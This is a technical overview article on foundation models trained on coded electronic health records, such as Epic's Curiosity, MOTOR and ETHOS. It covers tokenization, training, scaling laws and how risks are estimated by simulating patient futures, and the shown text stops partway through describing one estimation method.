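# Foundation models trained on whole electronic health record databases: uses, safety and validation

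## Health record databases and the idea of one pretrained model

An electronic health record (EHR) is a health provider's digital file on a patient, containing diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures, visits and notes. Providers use these files for treatment and billing, and researchers have long used them to predict who will fall ill, return to hospital or die. An EHR foundation model is an attempt to make many such predictions with a single model. Its developers first train it on the records of a large number of patients without a specific task, a stage called pretraining, and then use the same model for different tasks. The largest such model, Curiosity, comes from Epic, an American company whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients. Epic plans to build Curiosity into that software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions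 with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

### What a record holds

Health records contain both free text and codes. *Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about 80% of patient data is in free text, but most EHR foundation models use only the coded part.

Diagnoses carry codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The codes form a hierarchy. For example, E10 stands for type 1 diabetes and E10.1 for type 1 diabetes with ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and both belong to the block E08–E13, which covers diabetes in general. Researchers can therefore choose how finely to divide diseases. Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) count 22 groups at the top of the hierarchy and about 10,000 diseases at the bottom in *BEHRT*. American hospitals use an extended version, ICD-10-CM.

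Drugs are coded in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, which also runs from the general to the specific. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), which describes Epic's newest model, uses low-dose aspirin as an example. Its code is B01AC06, where B01 covers drugs against blood clots, AC covers those that stop platelets clumping, and 06 identifies the substance. Laboratory tests are coded in LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). A LOINC code identifies what the laboratory measured, such as haemoglobin A1c, an indicator of average blood sugar, and the number and its unit are recorded alongside the code. Procedures in the United States have CPT billing codes.

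Hospitals that share code systems still record data differently, so their records are not interchangeable. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) relied on clinical experts to map the laboratory and vital-sign codes of three health systems onto one format before training a joint model.

The larger difficulty is missing information. A code appears only if a person seeks care, a clinician looks for the condition and somebody records it. The absence of a diabetes code may mean that the patient has no diabetes, that nobody tested for it, or that another hospital did the test. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that deaths at home may also be missing unless someone reports them to the health system. Dates are unreliable too, and Kraljevic and colleagues point out that a chronic disorder can be recorded a year before or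 after its real onset.

Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023) moved every billing code in the data for *MOTOR* to the end of its visit, when clinicians could first have seen it. If the codes had stayed at the start of the visit, the model would have received diagnoses before doctors had made them.

Researchers then narrow the population further, because a patient with one visit has no recorded future to learn from. Li and colleagues started with 8 million British patients and kept 1.6 million, all with at least five visits. For the first version of Curiosity, described in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) kept adults with at least two face-to-face encounters within two years, which left 118 million people from a database of more than 300 million. Someone who sees a doctor once a decade hardly appears in such data, so a prediction about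 that person rests on people who see doctors more often. More generally, these models learn to predict what a hospital will record, which is close to, but not the same as, what will happen to the patient.

Pooling records from many hospitals closes some of the gaps. Epic's pooled database, Cosmos, holds de-identified records (stripped of names and other direct identifiers) from health systems that use its software. *The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021) was the first formal description of it. Health systems opt in, and Epic runs the database with advice from a council that the participants elect. The database excludes free-text notes. Epic uses a scrambled identifier to link one person's records from several health systems. Earlier studies had found that the underlying identifier matched patients correctly at least about 85% of the time, and a later study in Los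 Angeles found no false matches and about 3% of true matches missed.

Cosmos held records for 60 million patients in August 2020. Six years later, Epic's chief executive told the company's annual meeting that it held records for over 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters. Epic counts 2,358 hospitals and 52,500 clinics as contributors. Cosmos does not record care at hospitals outside that group, and Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves gaps before, within and after the events it does record.

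### One model per outcome, or one for all

A team that wants to predict outcomes from health records usually builds a separate model for each one. For every model, the team defines the outcome, selects patients, decides which features of the record matter and fits the model, often logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted to a probability) or gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together).

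Training a model for one task alone wastes most of the data. Steinberg, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique*, had 3.4 million patient records from Stanford's hospitals. Their dataset for predicting death in hospital covered 130,708 of those patients and contained 4,294 deaths. A model trained only on that dataset learns nothing from the other three million people. Earlier comparisons that they review found that bigger neural networks had little or no advantage over a simple model that used counts of the codes in a patient's record. Neural networks need many examples, and a single hospital system rarely has that many for any one outcome.

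The proposal is to train a model first on the records of all patients, whether or not they have the outcome in question. Their records show patterns such as which drugs follow which diagnoses and which test results precede an admission. A model that has already learned these patterns should require far fewer examples of deaths to learn what predicts death. Waxler and colleagues add that even with a database the size of Cosmos, each clinical question requires its own patient selection, features and statistical analysis, and a general model could spare hospitals much of that work.

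Counting the codes in a patient's record remains a hard prediction method to beat, and *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) still lists it among the strong baselines. When many predictions depend on one model, a single mistake in preparing the data can affect them all. So far, developers have also tended to train a separate model for each database. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) observe that the codes a model learns are so specific to its source institution that it cannot be used on another dataset without extra work to reconcile the two datasets.

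### Three ways to score a prediction

Whether the general model does as well as the specialised ones depends on the score, and three scores recur in this literature. An invented example can illustrate all three. Of 1,000 patients, 900 have a true 5% risk of a heart attack over some period and 100 have a true 30% risk. A model assigns every patient exactly the right risk, and 45 people in the first group and 30 in the second then have a heart attack.

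AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model here scores only about 0.66, even though every risk it gives is correct, because most of the heart attacks occur in the low-risk group, and nothing in the data distinguishes those patients from the rest of the group.

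PR-AUC summarises in one number the trade-off between precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of cases found) across all alarm thresholds. If a hospital raises an alarm for every patient at 10% risk or more, it flags 100 people, 30 of them correctly (30% precision), and finds 30 of the 75 cases (40% recall). Lowering the threshold can find more cases but usually reduces precision. PR-AUC suits rare outcomes because its score for random guessing depends on how common the outcome is. In Waxler and colleagues' tests of new disease, fewer than 1.5% of patients had any given outcome, so random guessing would score about 0.015 or less on PR-AUC, while it scores 0.5 on AUROC however rare the disease is.

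Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed risks. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome. Researchers check this by grouping patients with similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with the fraction who had the outcome.

If every prediction were doubled, 5% would become 10% and 30% would become 60%. The patients' ranking would not change, so AUROC and PR-AUC would stay the same. But a hospital that treats everyone at 10% or above would now treat all 1,000 patients instead of 100, including 900 whose true risk is half the threshold. Doctors who act on the predicted risk need it to be calibrated, and AUROC and PR-AUC can't show whether it is.

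### From BEHRT to Curiosity

The first models of this kind adapted BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. For BEHRT, Li and colleagues treated diagnoses as words and a patient's history as a document. They picked 15% of the codes at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to recover the originals from the codes on either side. The single model then predicted 301 conditions, and its average precision, a score closely related to PR-AUC, was 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points higher than that of earlier deep-learning models. Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2020) trained *Med-BERT* on masked codes from 28 million American patients and added a second training task, predicting whether a patient had ever spent more than a week in hospital. Their most useful finding was that models starting from Med-BERT and trained on 300 to 500 labelled patients did about as well as models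 trained without it on ten times as many.

A model trained to fill in masked events can use what came later in the record, which a doctor never has. Steinberg and colleagues at Stanford built CLMBR in 2020 and trained it to predict the next events from past events alone. Across five tasks, it improved AUROC by an average of 3.5% over standard methods, and by 19% when there were few labelled patients.

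Foresight applied next-event prediction to clinical notes. Kraljevic and colleagues used software to convert mentions of diseases, drugs and findings in the free text of 811,336 patients' records into codes, then trained a model to predict the next code. The records came from two hospital datasets in London and one in Boston. They advised against using the model for clinical decisions in its current form because it had learned from doctors' past practice, which may differ from current guidelines. A later project of the same name, using data from 57 million people in England, halted over permission to use the data.

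MOTOR was pretrained to predict the time until each of 8,192 codes appears, all at once, instead of which code comes next. It divides the future into intervals and gives each interval *p* a constant event rate λ<sub>p</sub>. The chance of remaining free of the event up to time *t* is then exp(−Σ λ<sub>p</sub>d<sub>p</sub>), where d<sub>p</sub> is the time spent in interval *p* before *t*. This method can use patients whose records end before the event, because those records still show that it had not occurred by then. On the same hospital data, switching from next-code training raised a time-based measure similar to AUROC from 0.862 to 0.887 for heart attack, but made almost no difference for fatty liver disease. Steinberg and colleagues released the version trained on hospital records, which covered 1.9 million patients. The often-quoted figure of 55 million patients refers to insurance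 claims data.

*Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (Renc, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shifted the aim to simulation with ETHOS, a model that generates a possible future for the patient one event at a time and needs no labelled examples of the outcome. ETHOS can simulate measurements as well as diagnoses because its designers sorted laboratory values and gaps in time into ten bands each, so that a test result or a wait becomes an item in the sequence (*METHOD*, 2025).

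Curiosity, which Epic first called CoMET, applies this method to Cosmos. The first version was trained on 115 billion medical events, and Waxler and colleagues tested it on 78 tasks. Each model's name includes its release month and year and its approximate size. Curiosity-0226-1B was released in February 2026 and has a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Curiosity-0826-4B has about 4.3 billion and also covers children.

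Curiosity takes a sequence of coded medical events and generates more of them. It is not a chatbot. Epic also has chatbots that work in prose, including Art, which summarises records for clinicians, and Emmie, which answers patients' questions. Waxler and colleagues used the design of the language model Qwen2, but they started Curiosity from random values and trained it only on medical events, so it cannot process English text such as a doctor's typed question.

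Developers promise three uses for these models. In zero-shot prediction, the model estimates the risk of an outcome without training on labelled examples of it, usually by simulating many futures for the patient and counting how often the outcome occurs. In fine-tuning, a hospital trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples for one task or on its own patients' records. In patient matching, the model helps a clinician find patients whose records resemble the current patient's.

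## Turning a patient's record into training data

Before pretraining, developers convert each patient's record into a sequence of tokens, the units that a model processes and generates. Epic's engineers fix the list of possible tokens in advance, with 7,105 for the first Curiosity models and 14,704 for Curiosity-0826-4B. Each sequence starts with demographic facts, followed by the patient's medical events in chronological order. Waxler and colleagues adapted this format from ETHOS.

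The invented example below follows the format of the first Curiosity model, with the tokens written in plain words. A man in his late sixties goes to an emergency department feeling weak. A blood test shows a potassium level of 5.5, slightly above normal, and he goes home with a drug that lowers it.

| What the record holds | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Demographics | male · white · aged 65–69 · record starts 45–49 years after 1970 · start of timeline |
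| Arrival | emergency visit starts · emergency medicine · complaint: weakness |
| Diagnosis of high potassium (E87.5) | E87 · 5 |
| Time gap | 15 minutes to 1 hour |
| Blood test | potassium · bin 10 of 10 |
| Time gap | 1–2 hours |
| Order for a potassium-binding drug (V03AE01) | V03 · AE · 01 |
| Time gap | 2–6 hours |
| Discharge | emergency visit ends |

Related codes share their first token, so the model can apply what it learns about one electrolyte disorder to the others. Thirteen tokens represent the time between events. Events less than a minute apart have no time token between them, and a two-year gap becomes four six-month tokens.

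The man's visit takes 14 tokens after the five demographic tokens. In the data for Curiosity-0826-4B, the average encounter takes 29 tokens and the average patient's record takes 1,685. The whole dataset covers 191 million patients, 49 million of them under 18, and contains 321 billion tokens. Both versions of Curiosity are trained on data from 90% of patients, and data from the other 10% is held out for testing.

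### What the objective rewards

At each position in the sequence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum, called the loss, as small as possible:

−Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the token at position *i*, and the tokens before it are the patient's history. A token for the top potassium bin adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. On average, the sum is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given history in the data.

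The training objective rewards a model for predicting what gets recorded, whether the cause is the patient's biology or a doctor's habits. For example, a model can lower its loss by learning that emergency doctors habitually test potassium in patients with weakness.

Every token also counts equally toward the training loss. Recorded deaths make up about one in 53,000 of the training tokens for Curiosity-0826-4B, so predicting them well hardly changes the total loss. Repeated diagnoses are far more common. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) point out that once diabetes or hypertension is in a record, it tends to reappear at later visits, and a model can achieve a low loss by repeating it. Their model, RAVEN, trained at New York University, gives a code less weight each time it has already appeared.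 RAVEN also predicts everything in the next visit at once, because the order of codes within a visit is often meaningless. In Curiosity's training data, diagnoses with the same date are in random order, and the model has to predict that order.

### Rounding laboratory values

A model with a fixed vocabulary has to round laboratory results. For the first Curiosity, Waxler and colleagues sorted each test's results into ten bins with the same number of results in each. Most results are ordinary, so most bins cover ordinary values and the top bin holds everything from slightly high to life-threatening. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, use potassium as an example because levels of 5.5 and 7.0 carry different risks to the heart but probably fall in the same bin. The man in the table would then have the same potassium token as a patient who needed emergency treatment.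 Other tokens, such as the drugs ordered, might hint at the difference, but the model cannot recover the exact potassium level through training.

Curiosity-0826-4B has 30 bins, with much finer divisions at the extremes. Nagarathnam and colleagues gave the highest and lowest 0.1% of results a bin each and spaced the other 28 evenly along a bell curve. The middle bins still hold nearly 9% of results each, but the top tenth, which used to share a single bin, is now spread over about nine.

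The new model's predictions of four laboratory values had 18% to 46% less error than the old model's. The new model also had four times as many parameters and different timing for test results, and Nagarathnam and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the bins. Lee and colleagues tested bins separately by training 156 small models on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They changed how they prepared the data but kept the training recipe the same. Using 20, 30 or 100 bins instead of ten did not consistently improve results, nor did using ten bins below the normal range, ten within it and ten above. These results are averages over many patients, which can hide effects on the few with extreme values. Finer bins allow Curiosity to generate more precise values, but it is still unknown whether they make it safer for those patients.

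A test result can be encoded as two tokens, one for the test and one for its value, or as a single token that combines them. In the two-token format, "bin 10" after "potassium" means a threat to the heart, while after "glucose" it may indicate diabetes, and the model has to learn each pairing from the data. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on the records of two million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Single tokens gave a higher AUROC on 73 of 74 prediction tasks, though the average gain was small, at 0.008. They also needed 39.5% less computing for pretraining because the sequences were shorter. The gain in AUROC disappeared when the researchers removed the values and kept only the codes, which supports their explanation that the difficulty lies in pairing codes with values.

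Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in adults, with significant gains in six of their eight groups of outcomes. Prediction worsened for only one individual outcome, high potassium, where AUROC fell by 0.023. Curiosity-0826-4B still uses two tokens for a laboratory result but one for a blood pressure reading or a weight.

Both teams also found that time tokens did slightly worse than just putting events in order. In Toronto, the best results came from encoding the patient's age in days in the position of each event, but that advantage did not carry over to the Boston adults. Lee and colleagues tried a clinician-designed format for intensive care data, which cut the number of tokens by 71% and the vocabulary from 17,752 entries to 397. Predictions improved for four groups of outcomes and worsened for two, so most of what the format discarded was of little use.

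Both studies froze the trained network and fitted a simple regression to its internal summary of each patient. Neither used its models to simulate patients' futures. A model that does this, such as Curiosity, needs a way to represent how much time passes between events, because their order alone doesn't show it.

### Keeping the future out of the past

In the table, the diagnosis of high potassium comes before the blood test that revealed it. Cosmos records the day of a diagnosis but not the hour, and Waxler and colleagues placed each diagnosis at the beginning of its encounter, after the arrival details. In MOTOR, billing codes come at the end of the visit. With Curiosity's order, the model learns that high potassium results follow a diagnosis of high potassium, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis. Curiosity-0826-4B also uses this order. When testing predictions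 of death from the start of a hospital admission, Nagarathnam and colleagues end the input at the encounter's start token so that the model does not receive diagnoses from later in the stay.

Laboratory results had a similar problem. The first Curiosity placed each result at the time staff collected the sample. If a laboratory takes three days to report a result, the training data show it three days before any doctor could have known it. A test record cut off on day two would then include a result that a hospital using the model on day two would not have. Waxler and colleagues acknowledged that this placement called for care. Curiosity-0826-4B instead marks the sample's collection with one token and places the result at the time it became available. The collection token is useful in itself because the decision to order a test is a clue to what the doctor suspects.

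Guo and colleagues tested a fuller version of this idea, with separate events for the order, the collection and the result. AUROC rose by an average of 0.007 in Toronto, and the method used about 36% more computing. The benefit disappeared when they applied the Toronto models to the Boston data, which did not record these stages. About 70% of the events in the Boston data also had no matching token in the Toronto vocabulary.

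Some codes are assigned only when a hospital stay ends, such as the billing group that American hospitals use. In *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed ETHOS in placing this code after the discharge and leaving it out of the input for predictions.

### Death, silence and missing data

The first Curiosity had no token for death, so the record of a patient who died stopped in the same way as the record of a patient who moved to another city. Curiosity-0826-4B adds a death token at the end of the recorded date of death, followed by the cause if the record has one. For everyone else, Epic adds six-month time tokens from the last event until April 2025, when the data end.

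These extra tokens mean only that Cosmos recorded nothing more. If someone died at home in April 2020 and nobody reported the death to the health system, their record would have ten of these tokens, just like that of a healthy person who had stopped seeing doctors. Unreported deaths would tend to make the model underestimate mortality, because it is trained on records in which these patients seem to have survived.

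The context window has to hold both the patient's history and any future the model generates, so it limits how much of a record the model can use at once. In the first Curiosity it was 8,192 tokens. An average record fits easily, but many patients had longer ones, and patients with long records tend to have a lot of illness. Nagarathnam and colleagues doubled the window to 16,384 tokens in a second stage of training. Their first method had worked on smaller models, but the full-sized model began to omit the tokens that end an encounter, which made its predictions of how long patients stay in hospital worse. They switched to a simpler method that left the original position settings unchanged.

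Both versions exclude clinical notes and images. The data include a hospital's billing record for a chest X-ray but not what the X-ray showed, unless somebody entered a diagnosis code for the finding. The newer version adds blood pressure, height, weight, about 5,000 tests whose results are words instead of numbers, and the dose and route of each drug. The data include drug orders but still don't show whether a nurse gave the drug.

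### Mixing patients in one window

Records vary widely in length. In Zhang and colleagues' MIMIC-IV training set, half of the patients had about 300 tokens or fewer, and one had 217,971. Developers commonly join all the records end to end and train on fixed-length windows cut from this stream. Patients with long records then supply most of the training examples, and one window can contain the end of one patient's record and the beginning of another's. Unless developers prevent it, the model uses the first patient's history to predict the second patient's events. The first Curiosity used only a separator token to mark the boundary, and Waxler and colleagues found this sufficient in their own experiments.

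Researchers at Imperial College London published two studies of this practice in 2026, both mainly on MIMIC-IV. In the first, *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*, Placidi, Liu and colleagues gave every patient separate windows, and average AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.756. They then picked a patient first and a window from that patient's record second, favouring long records less strongly than before. Average AUROC on four tasks rose from 0.834 to 0.842 on one release of the database and from 0.816 to 0.825 on another.

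That gain did not hold up in the second study, *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) trained each model five times from different random starting points, and a revised version of the same method did worse on average than the ordinary stream. They also tested a new method that sorts patients by record length before joining their records, stops the model from using one patient's events to predict another's, and draws more often from shorter records. It beat the ordinary stream by 0.6% on AUROC, 2.7% on PR-AUC and 9.3% on F1 (a score that combines precision and recall at one alarm threshold). Blocking the use of other patients' events accounted for only a small part of this improvement. All three scores also rose in four further comparisons, which included data from South Korea and from many American hospitals, but each comparison used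 only one training run per method.

The second study also casts doubt on the common practice of using loss to judge a model's clinical usefulness. Waxler and colleagues had recommended this after finding that Curiosity's clinical predictions improved steadily as its loss fell. With the new method from Imperial College, loss was lowest when patients counted roughly in proportion to the length of their records, but AUROC at that setting was 0.834, against 0.861 when shorter records counted for more. One likely reason is that the researchers measured loss on windows from an ordinary stream, where long records dominate. Loss can track progress while the data and sampling stay the same, but it is a poor way to choose between sampling methods.

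### How large a model the data can support

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The computing required is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling one means halving the other. To find the best balance, researchers train models of several sizes at each of several budgets and note which size reaches the lowest loss. They then fit a curve, called a scaling law, through these best sizes. Waxler and colleagues tried ten sizes at four budgets and obtained

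N = A·C<sup>0.520</sup> and D = B·C<sup>0.512</sup>

where C is the amount of computing, N the best number of parameters, D the best number of tokens, and A and B are constants. With a hundred times the computing, a developer should use about 11 times as many parameters and 11 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues had earlier obtained exponents of 0.58 and 0.44 on the much smaller MIMIC-IV, where extra computing should go more into the size of the model.

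The two exponents are almost equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as budgets grow and depends mostly on A and B. Waxler and colleagues estimated it at about 1,000, far higher than for language models, and suggested that the nature of medical events might be the reason. When Nagarathnam and colleagues repeated the analysis for the new model, the exponents were nearly the same, at 0.52 and 0.50, but the best ratio fell to about 75.

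In between, the team had added children and more types of event to the data and adopted the new token format. It had also searched systematically for the best learning rate, batch size and width relative to depth, and begun shuffling the training data, which the model had previously read in sequence. Each of these changes to training lowered the loss, but the team did not measure how much each contributed to the fall in the ratio.

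A similar discrepancy arose with language models, where two influential scaling laws disagreed about how fast model size should grow with the computing budget. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict through more than 900 training runs. When they copied the older study's recipe, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 depending on the budget. After they counted the computing in the model's last layer, shortened the warm-up at the start of training and tuned the settings for each model size, it ranged from 14 to 16. Epic's figure of 1,000 was therefore probably due in large part to its first training recipe. The figure of 75 may not be final either, because Nagarathnam and colleagues derived it from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing in their first stage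 of training, and checked it with only one run of intermediate size.

The choice of how many training tokens to use per parameter made a large difference to the finished models. The largest of the first Curiosity models had a billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or about 12 passes through the same records. The first stage of Curiosity-0826-4B used slightly less computing to train 4.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, or about one pass. The second stage, with the longer context window, added 436 billion tokens, which brought the total to about 176 tokens per parameter.

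These laws assume that computing is scarce and data plentiful. A single hospital usually has ample computing but limited data, the situation Gao and colleagues studied. They trained more than 80 models, with between 0.69 million and 849 million parameters, on the records of 1.29 million patients, going through the records 10 to 20 times until the models stopped improving. As the models grew, loss fell and then rose, because the largest models began to fit peculiarities of the training patients. The best size was 144 million parameters with all the training data and 47 million with half of it or less. When the researchers gave less weight to repeated codes, loss was still falling at the largest sizes, but predictions of new disease did not improve beyond 144 million parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MIMIC-IV, gains levelled off at 28 million parameters.

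Adding patients to the training data kept improving predictions. With ten times as much training data, RAVEN's average AUROC for predicting new disease within five years rose from 0.723 to 0.752, and Gao and colleagues conclude that a hospital would gain more from additional records than from a larger model. Even the Cosmos database is small enough that training a model with 4.3 billion parameters, at 75 tokens per parameter, uses all of the database's training records in about one pass.

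## Zero-shot prediction by simulating a patient's future

A pretrained model gives probabilities for the next token in a record, but doctors usually want the probability of an event over months or years, such as a heart attack within two years. Developers estimate this by generating many possible futures for the patient and calculating the fraction that contain the event.

### What zero-shot means here

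A labelled example pairs a patient's history with the answer to one question, such as whether the patient had a heart attack in the following two years. A task-specific model learns from thousands of these pairs. A zero-shot prediction uses none, although the pretraining records contain heart attacks and the model learned from them as it did from every other event.

Curiosity's input is the same whether a hospital is interested in strokes or in readmissions. An ordinary program then searches the generated futures for the relevant codes, so the hospital can use one set of futures to answer many questions. With a chatbot, by contrast, zero-shot usually means that a user types a question of a kind the model was not specifically trained to answer.

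Simulation can predict only outcomes that are recorded as codes. The first Curiosity model had no death token, so it could not predict death however many futures it generated. Simulation also cannot predict symptoms that doctors describe only in their notes.

People also have to decide which patients to include, what counts as the outcome and how long to wait for it. To test predictions of new disease, Waxler and colleagues made each prediction at the end of a randomly chosen outpatient visit between 2020 and 2022. They required at least two visits in the previous two years and excluded anyone whose record already contained the disease. In the real records, a chronic disease counted only if its codes appeared at two outpatient visits or at one hospital, emergency or urgent care visit. In the simulated futures, a single code at a relevant type of visit was enough. This looser rule would tend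 to push predicted risks above observed ones even if the simulations were perfect. Correcting the mismatch would not require retraining the model.

### Counting simulated futures

To simulate a future, software feeds the patient's history into the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the history. The model then calculates new probabilities, and this repeats until the future covers the required period or reaches a maximum length. The software then starts again from the original history. Because the draws are random, each run can produce a different future.

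Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely the man with high potassium is to be admitted within 30 days. One run might generate five weeks with no events, followed by a clinic visit. Another might generate a blood test after four days, with potassium in the top bin again, and then an admission. A program dates each event by adding up the time tokens before it. Since a time token covers a range, Waxler and colleagues use the geometric midpoint (the square root of the product of the two ends), so "1–2 hours" counts as about 85 minutes.

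If *k* of *n* simulated futures contain an admission within 30 days, the estimated risk is *k*/*n*. Waxler and colleagues generated between 20 and 80 futures per prediction, depending on the task. The method can also estimate quantities other than risks. For length of stay, they took the median time to discharge across 20 futures.

The estimate depends partly on luck. If *p* is the risk that the model would give after an unlimited number of futures, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from *p*) is

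√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 futures and a risk of 10%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points. With a risk of 1%, it is 1.3 points, which is larger than the risk itself. About 55% of patients with a 1% risk (0.99<sup>60</sup>) would have the event in none of their 60 futures and receive an estimate of zero. About a third would have it in one future and receive an estimate of 1.7%, the smallest possible above zero. The remaining 12% would receive an estimate of 3.3% or more.

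Rare outcomes need many more simulated futures for the same relative precision. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the risk takes about 144 futures when the risk is 10%, about 1,600 when it is 1% and about 16,000 when it is 0.1%. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) calculated how often 100 futures per patient would rank two patients correctly for an outcome that affects one person in 10,000. A patient with ten times the average risk would score higher than an average patient only 9.4% of the time, because both would usually score zero.

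In Waxler and colleagues' experiments, performance rose with the number of simulated futures and began to level off at around 64. Predictions of new disease were the most sensitive to this number. The plateau is a weak reason to stop at 64, because they measured how well the model ranked or identified outcomes across thousands of patients, and such scores can level off while the estimates for individual patients are still very noisy.

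Long futures take a lot of computing power because the model must run another calculation for each new token. In tests of two-year disease risk, Curiosity-0826-4B generated 60 futures of up to 4,000 tokens each, before any extensions. That is up to 240,000 tokens per patient, more than 140 times the length of an average record. When Solo and colleagues reproduced a study that used ETHOS, they estimated that its original software would need over 1,500 hours on A100 processors to generate 4.3 million futures. They cut this time about ninefold, mainly by storing intermediate calculations for reuse. Repeating the simulations every few minutes for each patient in intensive care would still take a lot of computing power.

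Simulating more futures reduces only the noise from sampling. As the number of futures grows, the estimate approaches the model's own probability, which may differ from the patient's real risk. *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky*, a 2026 Stanford HAI commentary, makes this point. If 60 of 100 simulated futures contain a readmission, the 60% is a frequency among simulations, and only a comparison with real patients can show whether it is also a reliable estimate of risk.

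### Simulations that stop too early

Some runs reach their length limit before they cover the period in question. If such a run already contains the outcome, Epic's researchers can count it. If not, nobody knows whether the outcome would have appeared later, and they discard the run. The estimate becomes

k/(k + c)

where *k* is the number of runs with the outcome and *c* is the number that cover the whole period without it.

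For example, suppose 6 of 60 runs contain a heart attack, 40 cover the full two years without one and 14 stop early. Excluding the unfinished runs gives an estimate of 6/46, or 13%. If those 14 runs had continued, the result could have been anywhere from 10%, if none had a heart attack, to 33%, if all did. The standard error formula doesn't include this uncertainty, and generating more runs with the same length limit doesn't reduce it.

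The rule can push the estimate up, because it keeps a run that stops early if the outcome occurs before it stops and discards it otherwise. For example, if the risk is 10% in the first year and another 10% in the second for patients still free of the event, the two-year risk is 19%. If 100 of 200 runs stop after one year, the 100 full-length runs contain 19 events and the 100 short runs contain 10. The rule discards the 90 short runs without an event, so the estimate is 29/110, or 26%.

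Discarding runs can also have the opposite effect. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded runs tend to cover more time or contain more events per month. A future full of tests and admissions uses up its tokens quickly and is also likely to belong to a sick person, so discarding it can remove some of the heart attacks that would have come later. Which effect is larger will vary from patient to patient. The direction is easier to guess for length of stay, because runs that never reach discharge are likely to represent long stays, and leaving them out would make the predicted stay too short.

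Epic reduces the problem by trying to extend unfinished runs, up to twice for two-year disease risks and up to four times for deaths within a year of an outpatient visit. It discards runs that are still incomplete. Waxler and colleagues exclude patients with no usable runs from the evaluation, but a hospital could not do this with a patient who needed a prediction. Stanford HAI wants developers to report how often runs fail to finish, and Nagarathnam and colleagues say further validation should include completion rates.

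The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way in survival analysis to handle patients who leave a study early, is a partial remedy because it uses each run for as long as it lasts. In the example with 200 runs, it would count 20 events among the 200 runs in the first year and 9 among the 90 still under observation in the second, which gives the correct 19%. Chandak and colleagues used this approach to combine simulated futures into curves of risk over time. The method assumes that runs that stopped early would have had the same later risk as the others, which is doubtful when the busiest futures are the ones that stop.

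### Using the probabilities behind each future

At every step of a simulation, the model assigns a probability to the outcome, but a simple count ignores these probabilities and records only whether the software sampled the outcome.

Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, developed a model on the records of 2.4 million patients in Los Angeles. It generates a single future for each patient, always taking the most probable token, and raises an alarm if the target disease is among the *N* most probable tokens at any step. They tested this on patients whose histories they had cut off three months before the diagnosis. With *N* = 1, the model found 5.7% of heart failure cases and raised false alarms for 0.16% of patients without the disease. With *N* = 20, it found 53.6% of cases, and false alarms rose to 10.3%.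 The method takes little compute, but it doesn't estimate risk, since even an unlikely disease can rank among the top 20 tokens if most other tokens are less likely still.

Solo and colleagues use the probabilities themselves. Their first method, SCOPE, adds up the outcome's probability at each step of a simulated future, stopping when the outcome occurs or the period ends. Suppose the outcome's probabilities at the four steps of a future are 0.2%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and the software never draws the outcome. A count gives this future a score of zero, while SCOPE gives it 2%. The final estimate is the average score over all the futures.

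On average, SCOPE gives the same answer as counting. At a step where the outcome has probability *p*, SCOPE adds *p* whether or not the software draws the outcome. A count adds 1 if the software draws it, which happens with probability *p*, and 0 otherwise, so the count also adds *p* on average.

Their second method, REACH, generates futures in which the outcome cannot happen. At each step, the software sets the outcome's probability to zero, scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and keeps a note of the probability *h*<sub>i</sub> that it removed. The score for that future is

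1 − Π(1 − h<sub>i</sub>)

which is the chance that the outcome would have occurred at one or more of the steps. For the four probabilities above, the score is 1.99%. The scaling makes each future without the outcome more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*<sub>i</sub>) at every step, and the product in the formula cancels this exactly.

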